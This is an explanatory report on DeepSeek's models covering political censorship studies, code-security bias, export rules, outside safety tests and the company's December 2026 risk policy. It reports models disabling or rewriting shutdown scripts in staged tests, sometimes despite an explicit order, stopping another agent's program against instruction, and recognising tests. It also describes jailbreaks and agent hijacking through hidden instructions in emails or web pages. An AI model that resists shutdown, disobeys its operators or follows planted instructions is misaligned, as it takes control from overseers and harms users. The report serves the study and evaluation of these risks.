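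*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) investigated what triggers the refusals, using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request was set in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, and in two invented towns, with nothing else changed. Some requests involved organising other people and others only expressed an opinion, with versions of both for and against the government. The four Chinese models tested, including one from DeepSeek, were much more likely to refuse when the same request concerned China. Organising affected refusals more than criticism did, and the models often refused to help mobilise people even in support of the government. Earlier studies of Chinese social media found a similar pattern among human censors, who tolerated a good deal of complaint but deleted posts that could bring crowds together.

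Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence that Chinese models are more political overall in what they refuse. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for the political ones. But they had only eight models to compare. Randomly shuffling the national labels produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the original difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence from changing the place name is much stronger because it compares each model with itself.

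The language of a question also affects the models' answers, not just whether they refuse. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked models to rate how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from those of Western models when the question was in Mandarin and concerned institutions, such as a case close to corruption. The paper describes this part of the work as exploratory.

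Most of these numbers are for R1 and V3, and they may not hold for V4 or V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek changed its training between those generations, and the rate can vary considerably between models, as it did between V3 and R1.

### Do political words make R1's code less secure?

CrowdStrike gave the raw R1 model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, including one with no details. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, this second model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

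With no added details, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or almost 50% in relative terms, which is the figure CrowdStrike uses. Each combination of details produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of at least five points, and as the most extreme result of 120 combinations, it is partly due to chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, all made the code significantly less secure.

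R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In many of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught the model to write bad code for particular groups. It guesses that political training gave the groups' names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to settle the cause. *R1dacted* found that the distilled model based on Meta's Llama almost never censored political questions, yet in CrowdStrike's tests that model often showed a stronger effect on code than R1 did. The effect on code can evidently persist without the refusals, so a company can't rule it out just by checking that a model will talk about Tiananmen.

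### American slants and American testers

American models also have political slants. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, tested V3 and several other models on more than 400 international crises. V3 favoured escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude did, but about as much as Google's Gemini and one of Meta's Llama models. All the models recommended tougher action when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia and China. In this test, at least, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its advice. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares R1's bias with that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

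The comparison has limits. American developers choose their models' slants themselves, and users can switch to a competitor with different ones, while in China one set of rules applies to every public chatbot. A 2025 US order requires federal agencies to buy only models free of what it calls ideological bias, but it doesn't cover what companies offer the public.

CAISI's independence is also open to question. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its report to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to treat the exact ratio of four with some care, but there is little reason to doubt the direction of the finding, since university researchers found the same tendency using different questions and methods.

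### What retraining can remove

Because the weights are open, anyone can try to remove the censorship. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so in February 2025 with a version of R1 called R1-1776. It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1-1776 their 10,030 questions, it censored none. It also kept R1's scores on reasoning tests.

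R1-1776's answers were less reliable than the original R1's, however. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer most of the questions, and asked two OpenAI models which version's answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original 58% of the time and o3 chose it 62.5%. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The AI judges can make mistakes too, but the results suggest that the original R1 already contained much of the information missing from its answers, and that retraining got it to answer but made it somewhat less accurate.

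*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other groups have removed R1's political refusals by editing the weights directly, largely without lowering its scores on standard tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in an R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, which helps explain why such edits are possible. It found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3.

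Retraining can also make a model stricter. Huawei and Zhejiang University built DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version designed to avoid political topics (listed among related reports in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, 2025). Huawei said the model avoided these topics almost every time in ordinary conversation, but much less often when users disguised the request as role-play.

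### User data and government bans

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores app users' data on servers in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support and assist state intelligence work. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with Beijing, but published no evidence. The risk applies to DeepSeek's own service, because people who run the weights on their own machines send the company no data.

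Italy's data protection authority was the first to act, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems within days, and the Czech Republic did the same that July. South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms. The Korean regulator had found that the app sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without their consent. In the United States, several states and federal agencies also issued bans. A bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices was before Congress when CAISI's report appeared, and the bill's supporters hoped the findings would win votes, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

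### Beijing's controls on releasing models abroad

In October 2026 China also began to regulate the export of its models. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The stated aim is to keep dangerous technology from spreading. The proposal would ban the export of tools that use AI to generate malicious code and require a licence to export AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

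Companies would not be allowed to export a model of any size trained on what China classes as "core data", the most sensitive category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, also mentions thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. DeepSeek's V4 is below the parameter threshold for now, with 1.6 trillion according to China AI News Digest, and training V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations. The ranking threshold could affect DeepSeek sooner, because a model can enter the top ten without being especially large.

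The draft would exempt models already in the public domain and grant automatic licences for future open-weight releases, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or API without an export licence, since the technology stays in China, but installing the model on their computers abroad would normally require one.

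While the ministries finish the catalogue, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer in advance, giving the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and had completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Under the ministries' announcement, companies supply information, and there is no mention of permission, so AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) overstates the registration by calling it state approval. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. Its registration probably covered the update to V4.1-Flash, which the company released the day after the requirement took effect.

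The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is leaving the flow of models open while making clear that it could stop it. The details support this: an automatic licence barely burdens DeepSeek today, but it brings the publishing of weights under state licensing, and the ministries could later make the licence harder to get. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and the registration requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

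## How safe are the models in outside tests, and what has DeepSeek promised?

Outside testers have repeatedly got DeepSeek's models to do things they should refuse. The newest versions are safer than earlier ones and still less capable of dangerous tasks than the strongest models, but in staged tests they sometimes disable software meant to shut them down. DeepSeek published little about such risks until 3 December 2026, when it put out a document describing the conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights, but the document was gone from its website the next day.

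### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and it also included two security tests. In the first, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using one common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, answered 94% of these requests, while the American models answered 8%, according to NIST. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

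Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, agent hijacking is an attack on the user. The attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing its task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio doesn't show how often the DeepSeek agents followed malicious instructions, but since no rate can exceed 100%, it means the American agents did so at most about 8% of the time.

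OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the evaluation, is also open-weight. NIST's combined figures don't give its individual results, so they can't show whether open-weight models in general share DeepSeek's weakness.

Testers with no stake in promoting American technology have found the same weakness in later models. In May 2026 FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, found that V4 Pro refused plain harmful requests but not disguised ones. In November Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that jailbreaks adapted to the model's responses lowered the safety scores of V4 Pro's August version by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia is a Chinese safety organisation and DeepSeek was paying for the work, so Concordia had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

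### Will the models let people shut them down?

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on the October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash to test whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. These percentages must be shares of repeated runs, since neither corresponds to a whole number of evaluations out of 34.

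The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, and that an operator could prevent most of this behaviour with a clear sentence in the agent's instructions. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that when work stalls or the model gets only a bare warning, "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The remaining 2% is more worrying because in those cases the model disobeyed a direct order. In a separate long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

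Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. Fangcun used the public API and took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. In the week after its release, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, so even rare failures could affect many users.

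In a broader assessment, Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It tested the model with and without guardrails, which are the filters and instructions that a provider adds around a model. For comparison, it also tested the April version and three rivals: Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

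In all five areas the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make it easier to learn certain laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was much more reluctant than its predecessor to argue for harmful positions, but clearly less reluctant than the other models.

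The model showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases.

| Tester and model | Condition | Model interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fangcun, V4.1-Flash (October) | Warning of imminent shutdown | 39% |
| Fangcun, V4.1-Flash (October) | Explicit instruction to allow shutdown | 2% |
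| Concordia, V4 Pro (August) | Without guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia, V4 Pro (August) | With guardrails | 12% |

The similarity between 39% and 40% means little, and the figures can't show which model is safer, because the two groups tested different models in different scenarios. Fangcun also tested its model through DeepSeek's own service, where some of the company's guardrails presumably applied, so its set-up was probably closer to the one in which Concordia got 12%. The comparisons within each study are more informative, because the tester changed one condition and kept the model the same.

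Both groups also found that the models often recognised that they were in a test. Concordia saw this especially often on two standard benchmarks, one of them for shutdown resistance, and urged care in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also treat an obviously staged shutdown as a puzzle to solve, so the test would overstate the danger. The results show that the models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown, but they are a poor estimate of how often this would happen in a customer's system.

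Under the terms Concordia published, it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results. These are good terms for a paid evaluation. Still, DeepSeek chose the evaluator, and an organisation that hopes for further commissions has some reason to be lenient. The unflattering results on shutdown and jailbreaks suggest that Concordia wasn't especially lenient.

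### What changes once the weights are public

Downloaded weights come without DeepSeek's guardrails, so Concordia's results with the guardrails off are the better guide to how a downloaded copy of V4 Pro will behave. The guardrails make a large difference for misuse as well as for shutdown. They raised the model's resistance to jailbreaks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With them on, its overall safety matched or exceeded that of comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often when they were off.

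DeepSeek recommends that companies hosting the weights add their own guardrails, but someone who wants the model for an attack will not add them. An attacker can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals, much as Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship. So a model with modest dangerous abilities can still be risky to publish, while a more capable one may be manageable if its maker keeps it behind an API and can block users or change the filters.

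### DeepSeek's safety work before the policy

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. They promised to search for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this pledge with the one that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The two share much of their language, and the Chinese pledge specifically mentions safety measures for open-source projects. But the Seoul pledge centred on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, and on what the company would do if a model reached one. DeepSeek made no equivalent promise for another two years.

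DeepSeek published its first detailed safety results in *DeepSeek-R1*, its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The company acknowledged that jailbreaks could get the model to give dangerous instructions, that better reasoning made those instructions more practical, and that users could retrain a public model to remove its protections. It had trained R1 partly on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It rated the safety of the model on its own as "moderate", about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

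DeepSeek rated its own service, which adds a filter, as considerably safer than the model alone. The filter flags conversations that contain certain keywords and sends them to V3, which checks the answer against 11 written standards. The service can withdraw an answer that fails. One standard covers crime and weapons, and another requires compliance with local laws and policies, so the same system can enforce both safety rules and Chinese political censorship.

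The paper compares R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks. R1 did about as well as the others on most of them but much worse on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes the HarmBench result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The comparison was somewhat unfair to R1 without external filters, because the other companies' scores included theirs. A larger limitation is that the tests mainly measured whether R1 would answer harmful requests, not how much its answers would help an attacker or whether it would resist human control. DeepSeek also collected some of the benchmark scores in April 2025, three months after releasing the weights.

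In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks. Digitimes noted that the evaluation's scope and timing remained undisclosed. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had given DeepSeek an F in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the lowest score of seven developers. In December 2025 the company's grade rose to the D range. Companies earn credit in the index for publishing policies and risk reports, so the grades partly reflect how little DeepSeek disclosed. Experts cited by Digitimes say Chinese companies keep such information to themselves because Beijing is wary of AI risks.

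### The policy of December 2026

The document of 3 December is a 12-page public summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the company accepts in the opening lines that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers, and loss of control.

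DeepSeek defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The relevant behaviours include deception, seeking power, self-replication and creating or improving AI systems autonomously, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The last is close to Liang's own goal of an AI that can develop its successor.

For each risk area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the second question: a model that can deceive but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one with both the ability and the tendency. DeepSeek assesses releasing a model's weights separately from offering the model through its own service. For every model it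 intends to publish, it runs tests without guardrails.

It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. Each risk area gets its own level, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still reach the top level for cyberattacks.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
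| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can show a safety margin, which is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

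The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. The policy also requires the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases.

At L2, DeepSeek says it will prefer the few safeguards that still work after release. For example, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. It also says its licence and terms of use cover the harms in question, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). But its usual MIT licence doesn't restrict use, so DeepSeek would have to release its weights under different terms for this to be true of them.

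### Would the policy stop a dangerous release?

The levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals, not on a fixed amount of danger. This is sensible in one respect, because if a stronger model is already free to download, publishing a weaker one adds little to what an attacker can do. But it also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. If a rival published a model that gives real help with biological weapons, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall from L2 to L1, and the company could release it without a red-line analysis, though it would be no less dangerous than before. Progress in closed models would likewise move an L3 model down to L2.

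Two other parts of the policy could limit this drift. DeepSeek says it won't proceed with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, and its risk estimates must record both a model's marginal contribution to risk and its cumulative one. The cumulative contribution presumably covers harm that builds up over many releases that each add little. Both parts depend on judgement because the policy sets no numerical limits.

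The policy would probably have changed little for V4 Pro's August version. Concordia found that the model was behind the best open-weight model in every area, so it would be L1 in all of them, despite its weakness against jailbreaks and the 40% result on shutdown. The committee wouldn't have had to approve the release, though DeepSeek could still have refused to release the model after the ordinary assessment. V4 Pro was also far behind GPT-5.5 on hard security challenges in CAISI's results from May, which suggests that DeepSeek is some way from L3 in cyberattacks.

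Outsiders will have trouble checking a decision at L3 because DeepSeek records the safety margin only internally. The company promises that each model will come with a statement listing the risks it assessed, summarising the results, including any external ones, and giving its reasons for release. That would be a real improvement, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis of the margin.

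The red lines come from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Adopting an existing public standard is better than inventing a convenient one. But DeepSeek has also paid Concordia to test a model against the risks the framework covers. A second evaluator with no part in the framework would make the results more convincing.

It is also unclear whether the policy still stands. On 4 December the Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed that the file was gone from DeepSeek's transparency page, and relied on copies that social media users had saved (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). By 5 December DeepSeek had given no public explanation, and there was no sign that it had restored the file. It may have been correcting a mistake, or reconsidering the policy after developers began to ask whether it was giving up on open weights. ChinaTechNews still described the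 policy as in force on 5 December.

If it does stand, it is a substantial change for a company that has routinely published its strongest models. DeepSeek cannot recall weights, so only a decision made before release can be fully effective. The policy puts its most demanding checks before release. Under it, DeepSeek tests the model in the form that downloaders will receive, and at L3 it withholds the weights by default unless there is a case for releasing them. ChinaTechNews describes it as the first Chinese policy on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight models.

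Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The conflict is unusual for DeepSeek because withholding weights could bring in more money. Its pressure to publish comes more from Liang's commitment to openness and competition for developers' attention than from revenue. That competition may be easing a little, since Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer.
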